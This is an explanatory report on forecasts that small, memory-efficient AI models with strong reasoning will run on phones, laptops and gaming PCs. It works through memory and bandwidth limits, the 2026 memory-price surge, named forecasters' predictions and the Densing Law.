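# Forecasts of small, memory-efficient AI systems with strong reasoning

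## How memory limits what a device can run

Several AI researchers, company founders and commentators predict that within a few years an AI system with strong reasoning will fit in the memory of a gaming PC, a laptop or even a phone. Today's best reasoning systems run across many chips in data centres because no single chip has enough memory to hold them. Judging the prediction requires calculating how many bytes a model occupies and how quickly a device can move them.

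### Parameters, tokens and the transformer

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a piece of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A 27B model has 27 billion parameters.

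Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of identical layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. In the attention part, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It scores each earlier token by comparing that token's key with the current token's query, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and averages the earlier tokens' values using those weights. This lets a pronoun pick up information from a name several pages back. The feed-forward part then transforms each token separately. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026), a survey of AI chips, the feed-forward parts contain about two thirds of the parameters.

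A model runs in two stages. During prefill it processes the whole prompt in parallel, and during decode it produces the answer one token at a time. *EdgeAgent* (2026), a paper on running AI agents on personal devices, notes that decode often accounts for most of the waiting time. In an ordinary ("dense") model, each decode step uses every weight once, for one multiplication and one addition. A processor's on-chip memory is much too small for billions of weights, so the device has to fetch them from main memory again for each token. It therefore matters whether the model fits in main memory, and a large, cheap storage drive is a poor substitute.

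### How many bytes a model needs

The memory for the weights follows from two numbers:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per weight. A 27B model at that precision needs 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 billion bytes, or 54 GB. At 4 bits per weight it needs 13.5 GB, and at 1 bit about 3.4 GB. Quantization means storing weights in fewer bits than the model had in training.

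Real files come out larger than the formula suggests. Quantized models usually carry a scaling factor for each small group of weights, and many builds keep some layers at higher precision. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B*, from a company that specialises in compressing neural networks, puts a good 4-bit build of a 27B model at 18 GB, which works out at 5.3 bits per weight. (PrismML's own most compressed version, with weights of roughly one bit, takes 3.9 GB.)

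Weights are only part of the memory footprint, the bytes a model occupies while it runs. Attention needs the keys and values of every earlier token, and since these don't change once the model has computed them, the software keeps them in memory. This store is the KV cache. It grows with the length of the text:

KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

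The factor of 2 accounts for storing both a key and a value for each token. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values that a layer stores, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value.

In a model with 32 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, to the cache. At 32,768 tokens, roughly 25,000 English words, the cache takes 4 GiB, or 4.3 GB in the decimal units used for weights. The same formula gives the figures that Patel and Singh report for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download and run. Its cache takes 537 MB at about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB at about 128,000, which is more than the 16 GB its weights take at 16 bits. Llama 2 7B needs four times as much cache for the same text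 because every attention head keeps its own keys and values. Designers have since found further ways to shrink the cache.

### Why bandwidth caps speed

A model can fit in memory and still be too slow to be of much use. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a device can move from memory to its processor each second. Since decode requires the weights and the cache for every token, bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

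tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Patel and Singh calculate this limit for an 8B model at 4 bits, which has 4 GB of weights, on a flagship phone with a memory bandwidth of about 77 GB a second. The phone can generate at most 19 tokens a second, somewhat faster than most people read. This excludes the cache. If the model has the dimensions in the example above and the text has reached 32,768 tokens, each step also moves 4.3 GB of cache, and the limit falls to about 9 tokens a second.

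A faster processor would not help much. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), a modern desktop or server processor performs about a trillion operations a second but receives only about 50 GB a second from main memory. It would have to perform 20 operations per byte to stay busy. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and is used in two operations, or four per byte, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data. Quantizing the weights from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory they need to a quarter and raises the speed limit set by memory bandwidth fourfold, which explains much of quantization's appeal.

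Data centres serve many people at once, so a chip can load a weight and apply it to a whole batch of users' tokens before loading the next. This reduces memory traffic per token. *MNN-AECS* (2025), a study of energy use in phones, points out that a personal device normally handles one request at a time, so it has no batch of users to share each load.

Real systems run below the formula's upper bound, sometimes far below it. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on Nvidia's data-centre chips, handling one request at a time. The L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the much faster H100 reached only 27%. The paper attributes the H100's low figure to the time the host processor spends launching each small piece of work. Such overheads matter less when memory is slow, so the formula is probably a better guide for phones and laptops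 than for the fastest hardware.

If a model is slightly too big for a device's memory, the device can keep part of it on the storage drive and read that part in for each token. *LazyWeights* (2026), a paper on small computing boards, gives the time per token as the memory time (or the arithmetic time, if that is longer) plus the bytes read from storage divided by the storage speed. Suppose a laptop with 150 GB a second of memory bandwidth runs a 13.5 GB model but has only 8.5 GB of memory free, and its drive delivers 5 GB a second. The memory time is 0.09 seconds, but reading the other 5 GB from storage takes a full second. The laptop therefore produces fewer than one token a second, instead of the 11 it could produce if the whole model fit in memory. On the smallest board in *LazyWeights*, a 7B model did not fit in memory, and storage speed determined how fast it ran there too.

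A widely used design called a mixture of experts can generate tokens faster than a dense model of the same size, but it needs as much memory. It splits the feed-forward parts into many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used to compute one token are called active parameters. Mixtral 8×7B, an open-weight model of this type, has 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active. At 4 bits per weight, it reads about 6.5 GB per token, so memory that delivers 153 GB a second allows up to 24 tokens a second. A dense model of the same total size would manage 6 or 7. All 23.4 GB still have to stay in memory, because the router may pick any expert for the next token. A device can instead keep the experts on flash storage and fetch each one when the router selects it, but this brings back the storage delay.

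### What devices offer in 2026

*Benchmarking pocket-scale inference*, from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests small models on the iPhone 17 Pro and the Galaxy S26 Ultra, which both have 12 GB of memory. An app gets much less than that. PrismML says that a 12 GB iPhone leaves about 6 GB for a model, its cache and its working space together. This is one developer's account, and that developer has a product that fits the limit. Artificial Analysis sets its limit for "small" models at 8 GB, including the cache for about 8,000 tokens. If PrismML's figure is right, a model can meet that definition and still fail to load on a 12 GB iPhone.

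Apple's *MacBook Air (13-inch, M5)* lists 16 GB of memory as standard, 24 or 32 GB as paid options, and a bandwidth of 153 GB a second. The laptop's operating system and open applications share that memory with the model. A gaming PC has separate memory on its graphics card. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* lists 32 GB for what the company calls its most powerful GeForce card, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* puts the bandwidth at up to 1.8 TB a second. The card alone can draw 575 watts, while Patel and Singh estimate that a phone or thin laptop has between one and ten watts available.

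The table applies the formulas to a dense 27B model on these machines. The speeds are ceilings for the weights alone.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth | 27B at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 27B at 1 bit (3.4 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship phone | 12 GB, about 6 GB for one app | about 77 GB/s | does not fit | 23 tokens/s |
| MacBook Air M5 | 16 GB | 153 GB/s | 2.5 GB left for everything else | 45 tokens/s |
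| GeForce RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | 133 tokens/s | about 530 tokens/s |

At 16 bits, the model does not fit on any of these devices. The table's row for the MacBook Air looks more favourable than it should, because a real 4-bit build takes 18 GB, more than the standard machine's entire memory.

The cache further reduces the phone's available memory. An 8B model at 4 bits leaves 2 GB of the 6 GB free, which at 128 KiB per token is enough for about 15,000 tokens, without counting any working space. That would be plenty for a chat, but it is tight for a model that reasons by writing a long chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, because that text also goes into the cache. Artificial Analysis limits its main phone tests to about 16,000 tokens of context and counts how often a model hits the limit without finishing.

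### The memory shortage

In 2026, manufacturers have strong reasons not to put more memory into devices, though doing so would make the prediction easier to fulfil. AI servers need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and The Indian Express' *More expensive phones, PCs* describes how Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have moved production towards this and server memory, where margins are higher. This leaves less of the conventional DRAM that phones and PCs use.

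Memory prices have risen sharply. Global DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments grew only about 4%, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price per unit therefore rose to about four and a half times its earlier level, though a shift towards more expensive kinds of memory may account for part of the increase. TrendForce, another research firm, estimated early in the year that memory's share of smartphone component costs had risen from 10–15% to 30–40%, according to Evertiq's *Memory price surge threatens global smartphone production in 2026* (2026).

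Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that Apple raised MacBook prices by $100 to $500, depending on the model, and set the starting price of the iPhone 18 Pro $100 above its predecessor's. Framework, a small computer maker, lost supply agreements for orders it had already taken and had to ship machines with less memory than customers had chosen. The prices of some of its high-end desktops with a lot of memory, which someone might buy to run models at home, have risen by about 70%.

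Capacities may shrink more widely. PhoneArena's *2026 horror* reports a TrendForce forecast that mid-range phones would settle at a lower capacity than the industry had expected (for example, 8 GB instead of 12) and the cheapest would return to 4 GB. Knight's *AI-driven chip shortage* cites a TrendForce forecast that mid-range laptops would normally have 8 GB and expensive ones would more often have 16 GB than 32. Flagship phones have so far kept their 12 GB. Gartner, a consultancy, also expected consumers to keep PCs 20% longer by the end of 2026, which would delay the spread of any new models with more memory.

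Wang (2026), in *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%*, reports projections that memory prices will keep climbing through 2027. On 27 November TrendForce forecast that DRAM contract prices would start to fall in the first quarter of 2028, as the Japanese phone site すまほん!! reported in *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026). SK Hynix's finance chief has spoken of a constraint that lasts through 2030, but the company sells memory and is signing customers to long contracts, so it benefits if they believe this. Even on TrendForce's timetable, models with strong reasoning on ordinary devices by 2027 or 2028 would have to run in about the memory people have now, so nearly all of the progress would have to come from making models smaller.

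### What "capable" can mean

Forecasters often say that a small model will be "capable" without saying at what. The word covers abilities that make quite different demands on memory, and a model can have one without the others.

Benchmark reasoning is the ability to solve self-contained problems with checkable answers. Artificial Analysis tests this with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Much of what a model needs for a mathematics problem is in the question, and a small model can make up for some of its size by writing a longer chain of thought, which takes more cache and more time. At the phone ceiling of 19 tokens a second, a chain of 10,000 tokens takes almost nine minutes.

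Broad knowledge is the ability to recall facts across many fields without looking them up. Artificial Analysis tests it separately with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, which also records how often a model makes up an answer. A longer chain of thought has limited use for recall, because a model can't work out an obscure date that its weights don't contain. The facts have to be stored in the parameters, where they take up room, or the device has to fetch them from somewhere else.

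Long autonomous work means working on a task for hours with software tools and no person checking each step. PrismML says such an agent makes hundreds of model calls, each feeding the next, so small error rates add up. If any error ruins the task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 200-step task 13% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 82% of the time. This calculation is crude because real agents notice and fix some of their mistakes, but it suggests that two models with nearly equal scores on short problems could perform very differently on a day-long task. Artificial Analysis's phone benchmarks include tool calling and instruction following, but no task that takes hours.

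## Who predicts small, capable systems, and by when

The idea of a small model that reasons well but knows few facts spread in 2025, mostly through people who described it as an attractive design. Forecasts with dates followed in 2026, from people who had seen improvement in the open-weight models they could run at home and extrapolated from it. Most of these forecasts define "capable" as matching a specific existing model.

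### Karpathy's cognitive core

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, had made the main argument behind these forecasts by July 2024. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, he compared training language models to a closed-book exam on reciting the internet. The training text mixes examples of thinking with many facts, so a model has to absorb both. He concluded that models would have to get larger before they could get smaller, because only a large model could rewrite the text into a form that teaches a small one to think.

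Karpathy named the small model the "cognitive core" a year later, in a post dated 27 June 2025 according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025). It would have a few billion parameters and run all the time on a personal computer. In the wording that *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* reproduces, it "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". Karpathy described a race to build one but did not say when one would be built. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay published a few weeks before his post, predicted that developers would turn from knowledgeable chatbots to "pure-reasoner" models and supply the rest through tools.

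The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy how many bits the core of intelligence would need. Karpathy said he almost felt that a core with a billion parameters could be very good. He said of a model that size, "I think in 20 years, you can have a very productive conversation." He expected it to recognise when it lacked a fact and look it up. A billion parameters at 4 bits each take half a gigabyte, which today's phones can easily hold, so his 20 years must be the time needed to learn how to make such a model good.

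Some later accounts give ten years instead. Gawronsky (2026), in *The Arrival of the Cognitive Core*, quotes the sentence containing "20 years" but then writes that Karpathy expected the result "within a decade". The confusion probably started in the interview, where Patel kept replying as if Karpathy had said ten years and Karpathy didn't correct him. The transcript supports 20 years, but it doesn't show whether Karpathy meant the earliest plausible date or a date by which he felt sure.

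Gawronsky also claims that the industry reached this goal in under two years with Qwen 3.5 4B, a four-billion-parameter model. He concedes that its answers to factual questions are often wrong or vague. Karpathy wanted a model that notices when it lacks a fact, but Gawronsky reports no measurement of whether Qwen 3.5 4B does this.

Karpathy bases his case for a billion parameters on the poor quality of training data. He told Patel that a random document from a leading lab's training set is mostly junk, such as strings of stock tickers, and that models have to be huge to compress it all, with most of that effort going into memory. If good models filtered the data down to the parts that teach thinking, and a large model then distilled its skills into a small one, the small one might need far fewer parameters. He expected steady gains in data, chips, software and algorithms, with no single one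 dominating. His lower limit was only an intuition that it should take "at least a billion knobs to do something interesting". He also wanted the model to keep some basic knowledge, because one that looks up everything can't think in its head.

Patel agreed with Karpathy that models will shrink a lot, but thought a billion parameters was too many. He pointed out that gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, is much better than the original GPT-4, which he put at over a trillion. Since models had shrunk about a hundredfold in two years, he suggested that the core might need only tens of millions of parameters, or even fewer. That trend can't last for the ten years he had in mind, because five more hundredfold cuts would reduce 20 billion parameters to two.

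### What Sam Altman has said

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described a more extreme version of the same design. Windows Central's *In Sam Altman's world, the perfect AI would be a very tiny* quotes him calling "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities" the platonic ideal. It would run extremely fast, use every available tool and take in a trillion tokens of context. He said OpenAI was not about to release it and gave no size or date, so it is better to treat this as a design goal than a forecast.

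The context would take far more memory than the model. At 128 KiB per token, as in the earlier KV cache example, a trillion tokens need about 131 million gigabytes, or the memory of roughly four million RTX 5090 cards. A personal device could offer something like Altman's ideal only if most of those tokens stayed in cheap storage and the model fetched a few at a time, or if researchers found a far more compact way to represent them.

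Altman made a more concrete claim in an OpenAI livestream, which *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research safety* (2025) dates to 28 October 2025. A viewer asked whether the company would release the original GPT-4. In the transcript from CEO Interviews, Altman replies that GPT-4 is big and "not that good", and that OpenAI could probably make something more powerful "at a very tiny scale". He was describing what OpenAI could already do. GPT-4 was also easy to beat by then, since the comparison with gpt-oss-20b was already circulating. He didn't say how small "very tiny" was or which test the model would pass.

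He added that the price of a given level of intelligence had fallen about fortyfold a year. Price is a poor guide to how much memory a model needs, because a provider can cut its prices by serving more users in each batch or by switching to a mixture of experts, and neither makes the model easier to fit in a laptop's memory.

Altman doesn't think small models would make data centres unnecessary. Eleven days before the livestream, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2025) asked him whether superintelligence might need little computing power, which would make OpenAI's investments a bet against progress. Altman said he was sure that people could make very smart models with much less computing power. He expected total demand to grow anyway, because people would find more uses for cheaper intelligence. OpenAI has a large financial stake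 in that being true.

### Pateder's extrapolation to 2029

Saagar Pateder, in *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, predicts that an open-weight model at the level of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from mid-2026, will run in 16 GB of memory by early 2029. He gets there by extending lines on a chart:

1. He measures capability with version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.
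2. He plots the best score of any model over time and assumes that it will keep rising.
3. Below this he draws a line for the best open-weight model of any size, which he takes to be about four months behind on benchmarks.
4. A lower line shows the best open-weight model that an average laptop could run.
5. For each level of capability and each amount of memory, he estimates when a model that fits will reach that level. The results form a table of dates. Today, he says, a machine with the least memory in the table costs about $1,000 and one with the most costs about $5,000.
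6. He warns that the dates apply to benchmark scores, and that equal performance in real work will probably come another 6 to 12 months later.

The last step moves the date for real work to somewhere between the second half of 2029 and early 2030.

By a rough calculation, models matching Fable 5 would have to halve in size about every five months to meet Pateder's forecast. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June 2026, so a four-month lag would bring an open-weight model of that level, at any size, around October 2026. That leaves about 27 months to get it into a 16 GB laptop. If the operating system and other programs leave 10 GB for weights, and a practical 4-bit build uses 5.3 bits per weight, the laptop can hold about 15 billion parameters. If the first open-weight model to match Fable 5 has 744 billion, the size of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, it would have to shrink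 fiftyfold in those 27 months. Pateder doesn't present his forecast this way, and a different starting size would change the answer.

Pateder calls his dates conservative because he assumes no progress in laptops. But memory prices are rising and manufacturers are cutting capacities, so the assumption is less cautious than it would be in a normal year and closer to what many buyers should expect. The index is a bigger risk to the forecast because two models can get the same total with different strengths. A small model could catch up with Fable 5 on the index by improving in mathematics and coding while still knowing much less.

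He also argues that many people won't need the best model. He writes that Fable 5 is much better than earlier models at hard software engineering, but that he hasn't noticed any improvement when it orders his burrito bowl. If extra intelligence adds little to most everyday tasks past a certain point, a laptop model only has to reach that point. What counts as "capable" therefore depends on the task, and small models may already be capable enough for some tasks.

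### Two forecasts for gaming hardware by the end of 2027

In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair, Ahmad Osman (2026) predicted that a single RTX 5090 would run "GLM-5.2-class" intelligence in roughly 18 months, which he placed in late 2027. He means a future model that can do what GLM-5.2 does with far fewer parameters. GLM-5.2 itself has 744 billion parameters, which take 372 GB at 4 bits, and the card has only 32 GB of memory.

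Osman bases his pace of improvement on the "densing law", a published finding that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved about every three and a half months. If that continued for 18 months, a model with about 21 billion parameters would match one with 744 billion, and it would take up 14 GB at 5.3 bits per weight. That is less than half the card's memory, which helps explain why he calls his estimate conservative.

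The forecast has less slack than this suggests. With 6 GB set aside for the cache and working space, the card holds about 39 billion parameters, so the forecast still works if the halving time is a little over four months. It fails if the halving time is six months, because the model would have 93 billion parameters and take about 62 GB. The law also comes from a study of pretrained base models on five benchmarks, none of which involves the long coding sessions Osman cares about.

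Osman's closest precedent comes from Alibaba's Qwen models. He reports that Qwen 3.6 27B, a dense model, beats Qwen 3.5 397B, a mixture of experts with almost 15 times as many parameters, and says the improvement took two or three months. His forecast needs a reduction of about 19 times, which doesn't look far-fetched by comparison. But the event's write-up of his talk adds that Alibaba's published results support the smaller model's lead only on some coding tests. The larger model still does better in several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning. Osman names no benchmark for "GLM-5.2-class", so in late 2027 his forecast could hold for coding but not for other tasks. His company, Osmantic, helps customers run models on their own hardware, so he benefits if people believe the forecast.

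Yuchen Jin, who comments on AI on X, set a harder target for about the same date. In a post that Hesam (2026) shared on 23 August, Jin predicted that by the end of 2027 a gaming PC would run "Fable 5-class intelligence locally at decent speed". He gave two data points. In 2024 a PC with an RTX 4090 ran Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens a second, and in 2026 one with an RTX 5090 runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, at about 24. (Hesam added that at this rate a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, would run Mythos-level open models by 2027. It reads like a joke.)

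Jin's comparison shows how much larger a model a PC can now run, and how much faster, but it doesn't measure intelligence, so it can't show when a PC will reach the level of Fable 5. Jin's gaming PC is also an unusual one. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes 142 GB, more than four times what the RTX 5090 holds, so most of the model must be stored elsewhere, presumably in the PC's main memory. Reading all 142 GB 24 times a second would require 3.4 TB a second, almost twice the card's bandwidth. The model is therefore almost certainly a mixture of experts, while Llama 3 70B is dense. Much of the twelvefold speedup probably comes from this difference.

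### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Capability | Memory limit | Date | Stated confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy, June 2025 | Strong ability, few stored facts | "A few billion" parameters | None | None | Large models waste capacity on facts |
| Karpathy, to Patel | Productive, human-like conversation; looks up facts | 1 billion parameters, or 0.5 GB at 4 bits | "In 20 years" | "I almost feel like" | Better data and distillation |
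| Patel | The core of intelligence | Tens of millions of parameters or fewer | Within 10 years | A suggestion | Shrinkage from GPT-4 to gpt-oss-20b |
| Altman's ideal | Superhuman reasoning with every tool | "Very tiny" | None | Not about to ship | A design goal |
| Altman, October 2025 | More powerful than GPT-4 | "Very tiny" | Already possible | "Probably" | None given |
| Pateder | Fable 5 on a benchmark index | 16 GB | Early 2029; real work 6–12 months later | "Conservative" | Extended trends in index scores |
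| Osman | GLM-5.2-class | 32 GB on one graphics card | Late 2027 | "Conservative" | Halving of parameters every 3.5 months |
| Jin | Fable 5-class at "decent speed" | A gaming PC | End of 2027 | None | Two comparisons of model size and speed |

Nobody in the table gives a probability. A forecaster who calls his date "conservative" thinks the system is more likely to arrive before it than after it, but he doesn't say how much more likely.

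Jin and Pateder both have Fable 5 in mind, and their dates are more than a year apart, but they may disagree less than the dates suggest because they name different hardware. If Jin's gaming PC is the kind that runs DeepSeek-V4-Flash today, it has roughly nine times the memory of Pateder's laptop. At Osman's halving time, a model needs about 11 months to shrink by that factor, which moves Jin's forecast from the end of 2027 to late 2028, close to Pateder's early 2029. If Jin meant a model that fits entirely on a 32 GB card, the same calculation adds only three or four months, and he is much more optimistic than Pateder.

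Karpathy's date, 20 years away, is much later than 2027 or 2029, but he is describing a different system. His model has a billion parameters, compared with about 15 billion in Pateder's laptop and 39 billion on Osman's card, and he asks for a conversation partner that is "a lot more like a human". His forecast and Osman's could therefore both be right.

### Those who expect models to keep growing

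Other writers expect the best models to get bigger. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* assumes that Anthropic's Mythos models have about 10 trillion parameters. It suggests that this scale may last until 2028 or 2029, when a new generation of Nvidia server racks would let companies serve models of 30 to 70 trillion parameters just as efficiently. At 4 bits each, 30 trillion parameters take up 15,000 GB of memory, almost a thousand times as much as a standard MacBook Air has.

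This counts against anyone who expects a laptop to match the best model of its own day, but not against Pateder or Osman, whose targets stay fixed while the frontier advances. Osman expects the gap between frontier and local models to narrow but persist. Sean Goedecke notes in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* that bigger models are better in general, and that one of their advantages is staying coherent for longer when they use tools in a loop. If so, small models will take longest to catch up on long autonomous work, and benchmarks made of short questions won't show that lag well.

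Small models could also become prominent because large ones disappoint. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario in which a shortage of data slows progress at the frontier and attention shifts by 2027 to cheaper models that run locally. CFG doesn't claim that this will happen. The scenario conflicts with Karpathy's account, in which small models improve because large ones are used to train them and clean their data. If he is right, a stall at the frontier would eventually slow the small models too.

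In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Neil Thompson, who directs MIT's FutureTech research group, expects a few companies or countries to dominate if only big models have advanced capabilities. If small models have them too, he expects the technology to spread widely, giving better tools to developing countries and cybercriminals. The world could get some of both if laptops can run models that meet fixed capability targets while frontier models keep improving, because a model can be good enough for a cybercriminal without being the best available.

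### How to make a forecast testable

Most of these forecasts are too vague to settle. At the end of 2027, someone could show a PC running a model that beats Fable 5 on one mathematics test and say that Jin was right. Someone else could show the same PC failing at a week's programming and say he was wrong. Here is one way to turn his sentence into a question with a definite answer:

> By 31 December 2027, will a developer publish downloadable weights for a model that matches or beats Claude Fable 5's score on version 4 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index when it runs on a PC with one 32 GB RTX 5090 and 64 GB of main memory? The score must come from the exact file that fits on this PC, with no help from models elsewhere. Both models must use the same harness. The PC must generate at least 20 tokens a second with 32,768 tokens already in context and answer each question within an hour.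 An independent tester must publish the result by 31 March 2028.

The memory limit makes the biggest difference. A PC with 96 GB in total can't hold DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 4 bits, so this version is stricter than Jin's example. With main memory raised to 192 GB, the PC could hold that model, while allowing only the card's 32 GB would make the question about as strict as Osman's. The rule about the exact file matters because developers often report scores for the 16-bit version of a model, while a home user runs a compressed version that may do worse.

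The harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context and feeds back results. A better harness can raise a model's score without changing its weights, so a comparison between two models needs to use the same harness for both. It also needs a fixed version of the index, because the publisher can replace the tests or weight them differently before the deadline.

"Decent speed" needs a limit on total time as well as a token rate, because a model can produce tokens quickly and still take a long time to answer. Willison considers 27 billion parameters an excellent size for a well-equipped laptop and calls the recent Qwen 3.8 27B excellent, but he found that it "wildly" overthinks by default. At 20 tokens a second, a one-hour limit would allow a chain of thought of 72,000 tokens, which is generous for a single question.

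Long autonomous work needs a separate question, because a high score on the index doesn't guarantee that a model can do it. The PC and the date could stay the same, but the tests would be projects that take a skilled person a full day, and the small model would have to finish as large a share of them as Fable 5 does. Speed would matter much more, because an agent that writes a million tokens during a project needs almost 14 hours at 20 tokens a second, not counting time spent waiting for tools.

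## How fast the parameters needed for a given performance fall

Osman's forecast depends on how fast models can shrink without losing ability. He takes his rate from the Densing Law, which Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They work at Tsinghua University and ModelBest, which develops the small MiniCPM models. The law concerns a model's capability density, which is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

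Xiao and colleagues found that the highest density among open-weight models grows exponentially. Each time it doubles, the number of parameters needed for a given performance halves.

### How a benchmark score becomes a density

1. The researchers trained six small reference models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters. All six have the same basic design and learned from the same text, at between 10 and 60 tokens per parameter.

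2. They related size to loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct output, so lower is better. GPT-4o wrote out reasoning for the test questions, and the loss covers this reasoning as well as the final answer. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, they fitted

   L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β)

3. They related loss to benchmark score. Most of the reference models are so small that they do no better than guessing, so this step uses better-trained MiniCPM-3 models with half a billion to tens of billions of parameters. The curve is S-shaped, because a score can't fall below chance or rise above the maximum:

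   S = c ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(L − l))) + d

4. They ran both fits backwards. A real model's score gives an estimated loss, and the loss gives the size of a reference model that would have the same loss after training on D₀ = 1 trillion tokens. This is the model's effective size:

   N̂ = ((L − b·D₀^(−β)) ÷ a)^(−1/α)

5. They divided effective size by actual size to get the density, ρ = N̂ ÷ N.

6. They plotted density against release date, kept only the highest values reached so far, and fitted a straight line to their logarithm:

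   ln ρmax = A·t + B

Here t is the number of days since Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023. The other letters are fitted constants.

The preprint applies this to 29 base models, which have been pretrained but not tuned to follow instructions. They include models from the Llama, Falcon, Phi, Mistral and MiniCPM families. The five benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice questions that need a lot of knowledge), BBH (logic puzzles), MATH (mathematics problems), and HumanEval and MBPP (short programming tasks). Where possible, Xiao and colleagues took the scores from the developers' own reports.

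The fitted slope is A ≈ 0.0073 per day, so density doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the highest density (R² = 0.912). *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a larger version of the analysis in November 2025. According to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, from Tsinghua University, this version covers 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months.

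Density rose at least thirtyfold, or nearly five doublings, from below 0.1 for the first Llama models to about 3 for Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B in 2024. The preprint also compares MiniCPM-1-2.4B, from February 2024, with Mistral-7B, from September 2023. MiniCPM matched or beat Mistral with about 35% of the parameters.

### What the fit rests on

The R² makes the trend look more certain than it is. A record of the highest value so far can only rise, and a straight line fits a steadily rising series more easily than it fits a scatter of all 29 models.

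The reference models are also tiny. The largest has 0.8 billion parameters, so any effective size above that is extrapolated. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) re-examined a later test of the law and also criticised the study behind the law. They object that its scale depends on "tiny in-house models" and that it leaves some obvious confounders uncontrolled. They also accuse it of statistical tricks but don't say which. In the study's defence, its researchers fitted the link between loss and score on models below 4 billion parameters, and that fit predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions fairly well.

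At a density of 3, MiniCPM-3-4B has an effective size of about 12 billion parameters and Gemma-2-9B has one of about 27 billion. Forecasts rely on the same trend holding at much larger effective sizes. For example, matching a 1,000-billion-parameter model on a gaming PC would require it to hold at about forty times the effective size of Gemma-2-9B.

The formula for effective size also becomes unstable for the strongest models. The term b·D₀^(−β) is the loss that even an infinitely large reference model would have after training on a trillion tokens. As a real model's estimated loss approaches that value, its effective size approaches infinity, and a small gain in score produces a huge gain in density. This could matter for recent models, because developers now train on far more than a trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues accept that researchers will have to keep replacing the benchmarks as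 models master them. That would help with scores near the maximum, but it wouldn't remove the trillion-token limit.

The extra tokens also help explain why density rose. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase to more and better training data, and Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence ask whether the law just reflects developers putting ever more computing power into small models. The cause doesn't matter to someone running a model on a laptop, because either way the small model is better and takes no more memory.

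Relying on more training data limits how long the trend can last. In the fitted equation, more tokens shrink only the second term, so the loss of a model with N parameters can't fall below a·N^(−α), however long it trains. Another elevenfold increase would also take the training set from 15 trillion tokens to about 160 trillion, and Tsinghua University notes that the supply of public data already barely keeps up with demand. Once extra data stops helping, further gains must come from better data, designs and training methods. Xiao and colleagues describe these as ways to raise α, the rate at which loss falls with size.

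### How much the halving time moves the date

Turning the law into a forecast takes one formula:

time needed = halving time × log₂(starting parameters ÷ target parameters)

Going from 1,000 billion parameters to 32 billion is a reduction of about 31 times, or about five halvings (log₂ 31.25 ≈ 4.97). This takes about 17 months if parameters halve every 3.5 months, or about 35 months if they halve every 7.

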